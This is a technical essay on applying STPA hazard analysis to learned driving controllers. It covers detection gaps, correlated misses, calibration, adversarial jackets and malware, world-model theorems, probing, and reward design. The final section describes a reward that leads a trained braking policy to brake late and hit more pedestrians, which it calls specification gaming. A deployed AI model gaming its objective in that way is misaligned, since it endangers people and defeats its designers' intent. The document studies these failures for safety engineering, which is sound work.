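Two experiments show why it is useful to separate detection from what follows it. Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a driving system that detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost track of the person and treated the next detection as a new object, with no history from which to estimate its speed. As the chance of losing track approached 50%, the system stopped predicting the pedestrian's path and did not brake. They count this as a perception error, but under the rule it belongs to the controller, because every detection was correct.

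*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway driving runs in which the perception system temporarily lost the vehicle ahead. Detection gaps longer than 0.4 seconds delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected. The detection gap is a feedback flaw, and the controller's slow response after the gap is a controller flaw. A better detector would shorten the gap, and a controller that remembered the vehicle for longer would reduce the danger from any gap that remained.

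Engineers can also check a label in simulation by replacing the detector's output with the true positions and rerunning the accident. When Piazzoni and colleagues did something similar in one pedestrian scenario, the car behaved unsafely even with perfect information, which pointed to a weakness in the driving policy.

Even with the boundary set, some feedback errors fit more than one category. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out that if the detector places a pedestrian far from the true position, an analyst can record either a position error or a missed pedestrian plus a false detection. This overlap does little harm, because the same people would fix the detector in either case.

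### Looking inside the network

An analyst could also extend the control diagram into the network. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components and found that all of them treated the network as a single box. The paper's method, DeepSTPA, divides the network into layers. In an image network, some layers extract features such as edges, and others combine those features into a result. Qi and colleagues argue that locating a cause in a particular layer makes hazards easier to identify and fix.

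They applied DeepSTPA to a YOLOv3 detector on underwater vehicles and to an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. Their paper presents only the braking case, which they compare with an earlier STPA of a braking system. The comparison focuses on how much of the system each control diagram includes. They reason that including more control actions may lead to more hazards being found. That is plausible, but a larger diagram doesn't show that analysts found a real fault they would otherwise have missed.

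The scenario classes are also hard to apply to layers, because the numbers passed between two layers usually don't represent anything an analyst can judge right or wrong. Developers may still learn something by inspecting layers, for example that a network relies on the background behind a pedestrian. But STPA's templates cannot guide that inspection until somebody works out what the numbers mean.

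### Five missed frames in a row

Thomas lists "measurement inaccuracies" among the common causes of inadequate feedback. For a thermometer, this suggests small random errors, which engineers can describe by their typical size and reduce by averaging readings. A learned detector's errors can behave quite differently.

After five misses in a row, the braking policy has no recent position for the pedestrian. Those misses take half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres. Suppose the detector misses a visible pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that five given frames are all misses is

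$$0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$$

If instead each miss makes a miss in the next frame 90% likely, the chance is

$$0.01 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.0066$$

This is about 66 million times higher, although the detector still misses 1% of frames overall. In continuous footage of a visible pedestrian, a run of five or more misses would begin about once in 32 years if misses were independent, but about every two and a half minutes with dependent misses. A test report that gives only the miss rate does not distinguish these two detectors.

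Treating the misses as independent ignores common causes, as did the one-in-a-billion estimate for the Mars Polar Lander's sensors. STPA offers some protection against this mistake. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, so an analyst should write down the scenario of five misses however unlikely it seems. The probability matters later, when engineers choose a remedy. If they make the policy remember a pedestrian for five frames, they need to know how often gaps in detection last longer.

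### Why misses persist

A frozen network usually gives the same output for the same input. Its errors look random mainly because the images vary, but two images taken a tenth of a second apart differ very little. If a detector misses someone because their grey coat blends into a grey wall, it will probably miss them again in the next frame.

Not every cause persists in this way. Salay and colleagues compare two reasons why a detector might misjudge the position of an oncoming car. They treat errors caused by rain as independent because rain interferes differently with each scan. An unusually reflective surface affects every scan of the car, so the errors repeat.

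*Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that image detectors often flicker, finding an object in one frame and missing it in the next even when little has moved, and that they often give different results for the two images from a stereo camera. A detector may flicker on objects near its confidence threshold and persistently miss objects unlike its training examples, so developers have to measure how long gaps in detection last.

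A worked example from Salay and colleagues shows how much depends on this. Their detector locates cars with LiDAR, which measures distance using laser pulses, and scans ten times a second. As the car approaches a stationary vehicle, it makes at most 55 scans. The tracking software forgets the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and at least five more are needed to interrupt braking for long enough to cause a crash, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. On 1,479 test frames from ordinary scenes, the detector missed 5.2% of the vehicles ahead, which they raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 is

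$$\sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l}\, 0.067^{\,l}\, 0.933^{\,55-l} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{-5}$$

Salay and colleagues consider independence appropriate for typical cars. But they write that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later scan too. In the extreme case that the detector sees a given car in every scan or in none, the chance of 14 misses is 6.7%, about 5,800 times the bound they calculated. The true figure presumably lies between the two. They leave a separate formula for unusual cars to future work.

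The size of the test set also matters, because it included only 67 frames of crowded scenes. The detector missed a slightly smaller share of vehicles in these frames, 4.5%, but the allowance for sampling error raised the figure to 11%. Crowded scenes therefore contribute almost nine-tenths of the combined bound on misses, even though they are rare. The final bound on crashes in this situation is $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for each tenth of a second of driving, which would permit one crash in about 126 hours. The bound is deliberately pessimistic in some respects, such as assuming a stationary car at every intersection, but it still depends on misses being independent.

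Piazzoni and colleagues tested how the length of detection gaps affects collisions. They connected Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and replaced its perception with a model that switched at random between detecting and missing the vehicle ahead. They could set the overall detection rate and the average gap length separately, and ran each experiment at least 30 times. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. Gap length had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

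Long gaps also occur in recorded traffic. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses three missed objects and three false ones from one scene of nuScenes, a public driving dataset. In one case, the detector missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. To avoid it by braking alone, the car would have had to decelerate at 10 metres per second squared or more, the highest value the metric allows. Steering around it would have taken only about 0.5, so the danger depended on whether the next lane was free. Duration mattered for false objects too. One that lasted 24 frames and called for moderate braking scored worse for disruption than two that called for hard braking but lasted three frames each. Six events chosen from one scene do not indicate how common long gaps are.

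The usual measures of a detector are precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects it finds. Neither accounts for the order in which misses occur. *EPSM* (2025) makes the related criticism that a system can score highly on both and still make errors that could lead to severe accidents.

"Measurement inaccuracy" thus covers a run of misses without prompting an analyst to ask about its length. A better prompt comes from *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), which applies the four types of unsafe control action to feedback as well as to commands. For the pedestrian detector, this gives:

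- **Not given.** The detector does not report a pedestrian who is there.
- **Given.** It reports a pedestrian who is not there.
- **Mistimed.** It reports the pedestrian too late for the car to stop.
- **Wrong duration.** It finds the pedestrian and then loses them, or keeps reporting them after they have left the road.

With the last type, the car can no longer avoid a collision if detections stop for too long. For the car that Salay and colleagues studied, the limit is 14 scans, or 1.4 seconds. In the LiDAR attack experiments, gaps of 0.4 seconds were enough to delay braking. The acceptable gap therefore depends on the tracker and the braking policy as well as the detector, and engineers can specify it as a requirement.

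### Unfamiliar inputs

A detector gives an output for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data. For example, a pedestrian might wear a bulky carnival costume on a clear day. The camera works correctly, but the training images contain nobody with that outline.

The handbook's closest entry is "unanticipated conditions in the sensor environment". An analyst who reads it should think of fog, glare and dirt on the lens, all of which affect the camera. The analyst is less likely to think of the costume, because a camera can capture it without difficulty. The costume is unfamiliar only relative to the training data, which the diagram of the operating loop does not show. The categories cover the failure, since the detector's output is wrong, but an analyst using them will look for it only if somebody thinks to ask what the training data left out.

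Salay and colleagues suggest filling this gap with CV-HAZOP, a method in which analysts model the steps of a computer vision process and use a fixed set of guide words to find ways of disturbing each one. The resulting conditions might include rain, darkness or unusual shapes. Developers can then estimate the miss rate separately for each condition and combine the results:

$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_j P(\text{miss} \mid \text{condition } j)\, P(\text{condition } j)$$

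This exposes weaknesses in rare conditions that an overall average would hide. However, conditions nobody thought of end up in the "nominal" group along with ordinary driving, and Salay and colleagues acknowledge that they need to split this group further.

Once the car is in use, a monitor can detect conditions in which the detector is unreliable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learns readable rules from examples of a detector's successes and errors. It groups similar conditions using features such as weather, road type, time of day and image contrast, and calculates each group's error rate. Engineers can then inspect the groups and decide where the system may operate. On the paper's driving data, the monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did while keeping the system available.

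Engineers can apply this remedy without retraining the detector, but the monitor uses only the features that somebody chose to measure. A costumed pedestrian on a bright city street would, by those features, belong to a group in which the detector is reliable. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* states the more general limitation that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of that system's errors.

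### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is designed to make a neural network fail, such as a printed pattern on a jacket that prevents a detector from finding the wearer. Leveson and Thomas include security in the analysis of feedback by adding just one question, which asks how an adversary could affect the information. They mention that it could be injected, spoofed, tampered with, intercepted or disclosed to an adversary. In their aircraft examples, an attacker fakes a wheel speed reading, delays it by flooding the communication network, or cuts the power to the sensors.

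The jacket involves none of these. The light that reaches the camera comes from a real person in a real jacket, the camera records it accurately, and nobody has touched the car. Whether the handbook's question covers this attack depends on where the analyst put the detector:

- **On the feedback path.** The feedback is the list of pedestrian positions, and the adversary has changed that list by changing the scene. The general wording of the question covers this, although the examples direct attention to cables and networks.
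- **Inside the controller.** The feedback is the image, which is genuine, so the question does not apply. The handbook has a similar question about control algorithms, which asks how an adversary could introduce a flaw. But this adversary introduced nothing, because the weakness was already in the trained network.

Drawing the detector as a separate box on the feedback path therefore helps prompt analysts to consider how it could fail, as well as separating it from the controller. A more specific question would help them more, such as what somebody could wear, paint or place in the road to change the detector's output.

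Attackers can also choose when to act, so a low average error rate offers little protection against them. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) compares two ways of tampering with a simulated car's perception. When the malware picked an object and a type of attack at random, the car braked hard in three of 131 runs and never crashed. When the malware chose its target and timing deliberately and made an object disappear from the car's perception, the car crashed in 32 of 101 runs of one scenario and 119 of 144 runs of another. The random attacks took place during ordinary city driving, so part of the difference may come from the scenarios. Unlike the jacket, this attack tampers with data inside the car, so the handbook's question covers it.

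### Overconfident scores

A detector's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

Ninety percent of detections with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Salvi and colleagues note that changing conditions can produce incorrect predictions with high scores and correct ones with low scores. High scores on incorrect predictions can be dangerous, while low scores on correct ones make the system less available because it may stop or slow down unnecessarily.

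Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration in the conditions that matter. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 to 1,000 detections, 900 from daytime and 100 from night. If 94% of the daytime detections and 54% of the night detections are correct, then 900 are correct overall, and the score appears perfectly calibrated even though almost half the night detections are wrong.

None of the handbook's sub-cases specifically addresses whether a sensor's estimate of its own reliability is accurate. Engineers can usually look up a conventional sensor's accuracy in its data sheet, whereas a detector produces a new confidence score for every object. An overconfident score fits under "the sensor responds badly", but that category is unlikely to prompt anyone to test calibration. The remedy is fairly clear once someone has found the flaw. Developers can compare scores with results separately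 for each condition, then correct the scores or restrict where the car may operate.

The taxonomy works well for one sub-case, information that the design leaves out. If the emergency braking car discards low-scoring detections, as SMIRK does, the policy receives an empty list both when the road is clear and when the detector has found something that might be a person. Leveson and Thomas warn that missing feedback is especially dangerous if the controller assumes a default value, and here the default is an empty road. An analyst who asks what information the policy lacks could discover this from the diagram alone. Engineers could then pass uncertain detections to the policy so that it slows down early. That would help with a pedestrian who scores just below the threshold, but not with one who scores close to zero.

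## Process model flaws when no model was written down

A controller has a process model flaw when its beliefs do not match reality. Leveson and Thomas count many things as beliefs, including the current state of the process, how it responds to commands, what it will do next and what other controllers are doing. They list four ways in which a process model can become wrong:

- The controller receives incorrect feedback.
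- The controller receives correct feedback but misinterprets or ignores it.
- Feedback does not reach the controller when it is needed.
- The design does not include the necessary feedback.

An analyst finds a process model flaw by comparing the state stored in the controller with the actual state of the process. In the Mars Polar Lander, the software stored a value that meant "on the ground" while the craft was still descending. A simulator can provide the actual state of a learned controller's surroundings, but the controller may have no stored value to compare with it.

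### How much of the model engineers can read

Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a parked van. Because the emergency braking car is modular, an engineer can check whether the policy's list of recent pedestrian positions still includes the hidden pedestrian. But the list contains only estimated positions. It does not record how quickly a pedestrian might step out or how far the car travels before it stops. If the policy accounts for these, it does so through its parameters.

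A recurrent network has an internal memory, a set of numbers called the hidden state that it carries from one time step to the next. With $y_t$ as the sensor input, $h_t$ as the hidden state and $a_t$ as the command,

$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, y_t), \qquad a_t = r(h_t)$$

The hidden state depends on earlier images, so it can retain information about the pedestrian behind the van. But training determines what each number in the hidden state represents, and nobody labels the numbers.

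An end-to-end policy without memory calculates its command $a_t = f(y_t)$ from only the current image $y_t$. If an image taken just after a pedestrian walked behind the van is identical to one taken when nobody was there, the policy has to give the same command for both. An analyst can tell from the architecture alone that the policy cannot remember hidden pedestrians. It is harder to tell whether the policy has beliefs about the pedestrians in the image.

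### The theorem of Conant and Ashby

Ashby's conditions for control, which Leveson adopted, require a controller to contain a model of the system or to be one. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove this. In their setting, a system produces an event $s$, a regulator responds with $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. The regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy

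$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response to $s$ and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes.
2. Using one response more often and the other less often, whichever way makes the outcomes' probabilities more unequal, would lower the entropy.
3. But the entropy is already at its minimum, so all the responses that the regulator gives to $s$ must lead to the same outcome.
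4. The regulator can therefore keep one response to each event and drop the rest. This leaves a mapping $h: S \to R$ from the system's events to the regulator's responses.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's events "seen through a mapping". They acknowledge that other regulators can be equally successful without being models, but consider these unnecessarily complex. The theorem therefore covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and its title is too broad. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping could be constant, so that the regulator takes the same action in every state.

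Low entropy doesn't guarantee safety either. If the only outcomes are "right response" and "wrong response", a car that always responds correctly has zero entropy, but so does a car that always brakes on an empty road and never brakes for a pedestrian, because its response is always wrong.

Another limitation for STPA is that the theorem's mapping $h$ goes from states to actions, which makes it a control algorithm in STPA terms. The theorem does not provide a separate process model that could be wrong while the control algorithm is correct.

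### Tuning constants as beliefs

Leveson and Thomas find beliefs in a much simpler controller. A PID controller, a standard design in industry, measures the error $e$ between the desired value and the actual one, and calculates its command as

$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

According to the footnote on tuning, the proportional, integral and derivative terms represent beliefs about the process dynamics. If those beliefs are wrong, the controller may become unstable or issue unsafe commands.

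A van's speed controller might use only a proportional term, with a constant of 3,000 newtons for each metre per second of error. An engineer could have chosen this constant for a 1,500 kg van that should accelerate by 2 m/s² per unit of error, or for a 1,000 kg van that should accelerate by 3 m/s² per unit. If the loaded van weighs 3,000 kg, it accelerates by only 1 m/s² per unit. An analyst could say that the controller's process model has the wrong mass or that its control rule is too gentle, since the constant is consistent with both.

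By the footnote's reasoning, the parameters of a trained policy also contain beliefs about the process. But a braking policy may have millions of parameters that nobody chose individually, while the engineer who tuned the van can explain the constant.

### Models that an observer attributes

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that applies to every good regulator. An agent has an update function, which changes its internal state when a sensor reading arrives, and a readout function, which turns that state into an action. The agent is a good regulator if, from a suitable start, it and its environment can stay within a set of acceptable joint states forever. An observer can then treat each internal state as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs change consistently as readings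 arrive.

On this account even a doorstop has a model, consisting of one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that this interpretation is trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They also emphasise that the model depends partly on the observer. The same system usually allows many interpretations, and if one is correct, something outside the system makes it so, such as what the designer intended.

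This construction is of little use for explaining accidents. It starts from a set of joint states that the agent and environment never leave once in it. If the observer chooses the largest such set, the attributed belief is false exactly when the agent and environment are outside the set, which is also exactly when they will eventually reach an unacceptable state. Calling the belief false then means only that the controller is heading for an accident, and an analyst still has to find out why.

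### Recovering a model from behaviour

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a world model more strictly, as an estimate of the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state.

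They consider agents that receive a goal along with the state of the environment. A goal can have up to $n$ steps, and the agent's chance of achieving it may fall short of the best possible chance by at most a fraction $\delta$. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can estimate each transition probability $p$ from its choices, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

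Suppose a car's wheels lock with probability $p$ when it brakes hard on a wet road. A researcher tells the agent that it will succeed over 50 such stops if it first signals left and the wheels then lock at most $k$ times, or if it first signals right and they lock more than $k$ times. A competent agent will usually choose the likelier option, so its signal is evidence about $p$. The researcher repeats the test with different values of $k$. If the agent switches from right to left at about $k = 10$, then $p$ is about 10/50, or 0.2.

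Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. As the agents learned to achieve longer goals, the average error in the recovered model still fell at about the rate expected from the theorem.

The theorem does not apply to the emergency braking policy, which has a single reward and no goal input, so nobody can offer it such a choice. The theorem also requires the agent to observe the full state, but a camera cannot see behind a van. It further requires that every state be reachable from every other, but there is no way back from a fatal collision except in a simulator that resets. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no model if it pursues only goals that its next action can achieve.

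Rare events are a problem even for an agent that meets the conditions. If $n = 50$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the true probability is 0.01, the permitted error is about 0.021, so the agent could act as if the event never happened. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van may be about that rare.

Two later papers relax some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. But Cifuentes points out that such an agent may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it need not know the underlying world at all. For a driving policy, "do not hit anyone" is a goal about the world, while "keep pedestrians out of the centre of the image" is a goal about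 observations.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests one transition at a time instead of assuming that the agent is competent at everything, which suits systems where success depends on a few critical steps. With the same values of $n$, $\delta$ and $p$, its bound on the error is about 0.011, roughly half the earlier figure but still larger than the probability itself. The test also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check whether an agent acts on something engineers already know, such as how often wheels lock on a wet road, but it cannot reveal a hazard they have not measured. The paper also proves that any model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour will differ from the real dynamics outside the transitions that pass the test.

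These results concern how closely an agent's behaviour reflects the true dynamics, but an analyst who suspects a process model flaw wants to know the controller's own beliefs, especially the false ones. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that would recover those beliefs, but it assumes the agent already has a model and acts almost consistently with it. They also make no claim about whether an agent uses the model its policy encodes.

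### Looking for beliefs inside the network

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) look for evidence of a model in a network's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. Their basic test is whether a simple function, called a probe, can turn the activations into a description of the world that people understand. They don't accept good behaviour as enough evidence, because a lookup table could predict every board position in noughts and crosses, yet it would be odd to say that the table has a model of the game.

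Engineers could apply this to an end-to-end braking policy in a simulator:

1. They record the policy's activations for many images, along with the true distance to the nearest pedestrian.
2. They fit a linear probe that predicts the distance from the activations, and test it on new images.
3. They check that a linear function of the raw pixels cannot do the same. If it can, the information was already easy to read in the input, and the network has not learned it.
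4. They alter the activations on an empty road until the probe reads "pedestrian at 10 metres", and see whether the policy brakes. If it does not, the policy may not use this information.

Researchers have found representations of this kind in trained networks. Li and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, whose activations encode the state of the board. They also cite a 2023 study of navigation agents that seem to form internal maps although nobody built an explicit model into them. The navigation result is more relevant because those agents choose actions, as a braking policy does. But researchers who study Othello know in advance to look for the contents of 64 squares, and there is no comparable list of what to look for in a policy's representation of a street.

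Richens and colleagues raise two objections to probes. Because researchers train a probe on the correct answers, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe or both. A probe may also need refitting after distribution shift. The second objection is serious for hazard analysis, because a policy's beliefs are most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, where the probe is also least reliable.

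### Why belief and rule can be inseparable

Any controller can be written as a belief update $U$ followed by a decision rule $D$:

$$b_t = U(b_{t-1}, y_t), \qquad a_t = D(b_t)$$

Now take any reversible function $T$ and replace each belief $b$ with $b' = T(b)$. To compensate, change the update and the rule to

$$U'(b', y) = T\big(U(T^{-1}(b'), y)\big), \qquad D'(b') = D\big(T^{-1}(b')\big)$$

If the two controllers start from matching beliefs, then $b'_t = T(b_t)$ at every step, so $D'(b'_t) = D(b_t)$ and they give the same commands for every sequence of inputs. This matters because the beliefs are probabilities, and $T$ can turn an accurate probability into an inaccurate one.

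Suppose that failing to brake for a pedestrian costs 99 and braking needlessly costs 1. If the probability that a pedestrian is in the path is $p$, the expected cost is $99p$ without braking and $1-p$ with braking. Braking is therefore right when

$$99p > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.01$$

In one situation, the available evidence supports a probability of 0.3. The expected cost is then 29.7 without braking and 0.7 with it, so the car should clearly brake. Neither of these controllers does:

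| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Brakes when belief exceeds | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Command | No brake | No brake |
| Flaw | Inadequate control algorithm | Inadequate process model |
| Remedy | Lower the threshold to 0.01 | Correct the belief |

Better perception would not help Controller A, because its belief is already accurate. Lowering Controller B's threshold to 0.002 would make it brake here. But if its beliefs are accurate in other situations, it would also brake for risks as small as a fifth of the level that justifies braking.

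If B's belief were always the same increasing function of A's, one that turns 0.3 into 0.003 and 0.5 into 0.01, the two controllers would behave identically everywhere and no amount of test driving could distinguish them. Engineers could repair B's braking by adjusting either the belief or the threshold, but adjusting only the threshold would not correct anything else that uses the belief. If a warning light comes on at a probability of 0.1, for example, B's belief of 0.003 would keep the light off even after the braking threshold was lowered.

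Thomas's four scenario classes don't require analysts to distinguish control algorithm flaws from process model flaws, because both belong to controller behaviour. The difficulty arises within that class, where analysts have to choose between the two. They could read the code of hand-written software to decide, but they can't tell the two flaws apart in a learned policy if they can observe only its behaviour.

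### Evidence that separates belief from rule

In a modular car whose detector sends the policy a probability, engineers can replace that probability with 0.3 and see whether the car brakes. Controller A still does not brake, but Controller B does, because 0.3 is above its threshold. Engineers can also check whether the detector is well calibrated at low probabilities.

If engineers fit a probe to what actually happened, it learns to convert B's 0.003 into 0.3, so it gives the same reading for both controllers. A probe can still help show whether the policy detected the pedestrian. If no probe can find the pedestrian in the activations, the policy probably did not detect them, and engineers should work on perception. If a probe finds the pedestrian easily, the policy had the information but either underestimated the danger or required too much certainty.

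Some policies receive the costs as an input. Engineers can then keep the image fixed and raise the cost $C$ of a collision until the car brakes. A controller with the correct rule starts to brake when

$$C > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This is about 2.3 if its belief is 0.3, and about 332 if its belief is 0.003. But engineers can work out the belief this way only if the rule is correct, which is part of what they are trying to find out. Richens and colleagues describe a similar relationship between an agent's world model, goal and policy, in which researchers can work out any one from the other two, but a record of the car's behaviour provides only the policy.

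Training records can help identify the flaw. If the reward used the 99-to-1 costs and the policy performed almost perfectly in the training simulator, a threshold of 0.5 is unlikely, and a false belief in unfamiliar conditions is the better explanation. The reward may also express the wrong objective, which is a flaw in the control algorithm.

Engineers can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the network output a collision probability and letting a separate, written rule decide when to brake based on that number alone. Outputting a probability alongside the network's command is not enough, because the command may not depend on the probability.

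### Missing classes, spurious correlations and outdated beliefs

Three common flaws in learned controllers fit the handbook's sub-cases to different degrees. Their place also depends on the controller's boundary, which in the modular car runs between the detector and the policy:

| Flaw | Modular car | End-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object class | Necessary feedback does not exist | Correct feedback is ignored |
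| Spurious correlation in perception | Incorrect feedback | Correct feedback is misinterpreted |
| Outdated belief about the current state | Feedback does not arrive when needed | The same, if the policy has memory |
| Outdated belief about how the process behaves | No clear sub-case | No clear sub-case |

An object class is missing when the controller has no category for something it meets. Suppose the detector recognises pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and a loose horse is standing in the road. The policy receives an empty list of objects. An analyst can find this flaw in advance by reading the detector's classes and asking what else might be in the road. Engineers could then add a class for horses, or a general one for any large obstacle.

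An end-to-end policy may receive a clear image of a horse and still ignore it. Leveson and Thomas mention that a controller may ignore correct feedback because it lacks a process model with the conditions needed to update, which describes this case well. But the analyst has no list of object classes to read, and can only test the policy with objects that somebody thinks of.

A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that does not hold reliably in use. Suppose developers train an end-to-end policy on 1,000 scenes with a pedestrian in the road, 980 of them at zebra crossings, and 1,000 scenes without one, 20 of them at crossings. A policy that brakes for painted stripes would be right in 1,960 of the 2,000 scenes, or 98%. If half the pedestrians in a new city cross elsewhere, the policy would fail to brake for that half.

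In the handbook, misinterpreted feedback includes feedback that the controller takes to represent something else. Thomas turns this into a useful fill-in-the-blank prompt, in which the controller interprets one thing as an indicator of another. An analyst could write that the policy interprets stripes as an indicator of a pedestrian. But the analyst first has to suspect that stripes matter, which probably means knowing what the training scenes had in common. Engineers can then test the idea with pairs of images that differ only in whether the stripes are there.

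A policy can be very capable in its own environment and still rely on such a pattern. Richens and colleagues explain that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which of two related variables causes the other, and that it needs this knowledge only to cope with changes in the environment. It is also hard to tell a false belief from a rule. A car that slows at an empty crossing may wrongly treat the stripes as a pedestrian, or it may follow a sensible rule to slow at crossings. If it fails to brake for a pedestrian elsewhere, that is better evidence of a flaw.

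One form of outdated belief concerns the current state and goes out of date within seconds, as when a tracker keeps a pedestrian's old position after detections stop. The handbook covers this as feedback that does not arrive when needed. Thomas also asks whether the controller relies on a default belief before any feedback arrives. This question applies well to a recurrent network because its hidden state needs an initial value.

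A belief about how the process behaves can go out of date over years. Suppose developers trained the braking policy before electric scooters became common. Someone three metres from the car's path takes about 2.1 seconds to reach it at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, but only about half a second on a scooter at 20 km/h. The detector may report the rider's position correctly while the policy still responds as it would to a person on foot. Conant and Ashby wrote that the best regulator's mapping must change if the statistics of the system change, but a frozen policy's mapping is fixed.

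The four sub-cases explain false beliefs through feedback, but here the feedback is correct and the false belief is in the policy's parameters. An analyst could call it misinterpreted feedback, or classify it as a control algorithm flaw, where the handbook lists algorithms that become inadequate over time. Either label could lead engineers to retrain the policy with scooter riders in the data, but to know when retraining has become necessary, they need feedback the original design did not include, such as regular measurements of how fast people enter the road.

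## Control algorithm flaws when the algorithm is trained

Leveson and Thomas list three ways a control algorithm can be inadequate, all of which assume that somebody specified it: the specification is flawed, the implementation is flawed, or the algorithm becomes inadequate over time. In one of their examples, an aircraft's crew leaves a faulty braking computer switched on because the operating procedures do not include an instruction to switch it off. An analyst can find this flaw by reading the procedures, but a trained braking policy has none, so the analyst first has to decide what to treat as its specification.

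### Three candidates for the specification

The safety requirement is the obvious candidate for a trained algorithm's specification. Analysts obtain it by inverting an unsafe control action, so UCA-1 becomes "The braking policy must brake when a pedestrian is in the path." This states what engineers want but not how early or how hard to brake, so many policies could satisfy it.

The training objective is more detailed. The reward that Chae and colleagues used scores every possible way of braking, but the training procedure still has to determine which command to give in a particular situation.

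The network's trained weights determine the command for every input, and they are the only candidate for the control algorithm that is literally an algorithm. However, nobody can read them as a description of what the car should do, and a policy that runs correctly cannot violate them.

The same failure can be a flawed specification or a flawed implementation, depending on which candidate the analyst chooses:

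| Failure | Requirement is the specification | Reward is the specification | Weights are the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought to require braking for animals | Specification | Specification | Specification |
| Late braking earns a higher reward than early braking | Implementation | Specification | Specification |
| The policy learned to brake for crossings instead of pedestrians | Implementation | Implementation | Specification |
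| Compressing the network for the car's processor changed some commands | Implementation | Implementation | Implementation |

Each row corresponds to a different development step. Developers turn what they want into a requirement, the requirement into a reward, the reward into weights, and the weights into a running program. The handbook's categories cover all four failures but distinguish them only if analysts agree on which candidate to use. Recording the step at which the failure arose is more useful, because it shows what engineers need to change.

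Conventional software also goes through several stages, and engineers can disagree about which document is the real specification, but they can compare the code with the requirement line by line. They cannot do this with millions of weights, so they have to find failures at the third step by testing.

### A reward that favours late braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian who is standing in the road. Its reward is a simplified version of the one Chae and colleagues used. Each metre per second of speed that the car loses at a distance of $d$ metres costs $0.001d^2 + 0.1$ points, and any collision costs 100 points. The total cost of braking to a stop is therefore

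$$\int_0^{10} (0.001\,d^2 + 0.1)\,dv$$

where $d$ is the distance at which the car has speed $v$. Two policies both aim to stop five metres short of the pedestrian. One brakes gently from 40 metres away and the other brakes firmly from 15 metres. The collision rates below are invented, but it is plausible that a car which brakes late has more accidents on slippery roads.

| | Early braking | Late braking |
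|---|---:|---:|
| Deceleration | 1.4 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Points lost through braking | 4.87 | 1.78 |
| Chance of a collision | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Average points lost through collisions | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Average score | −4.88 | −2.78 |

The late policy scores higher, although it hits 100 times as many pedestrians. Better training would not fix this, because a procedure that maximises this reward should choose late braking. This flaw is called reward misspecification. The resulting behaviour is a form of specification gaming, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines as optimising an explicit metric in a way that violates the spirit of the task.

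Developers could raise the penalty for a collision. The early policy scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 311 points. But a very large penalty could favor a policy that few drivers would accept. For example, a third policy that slows to walking pace whenever anyone is in sight would lose 50 points per encounter but never hit anybody. It would score highest once the penalty exceeds about 451,000 points.

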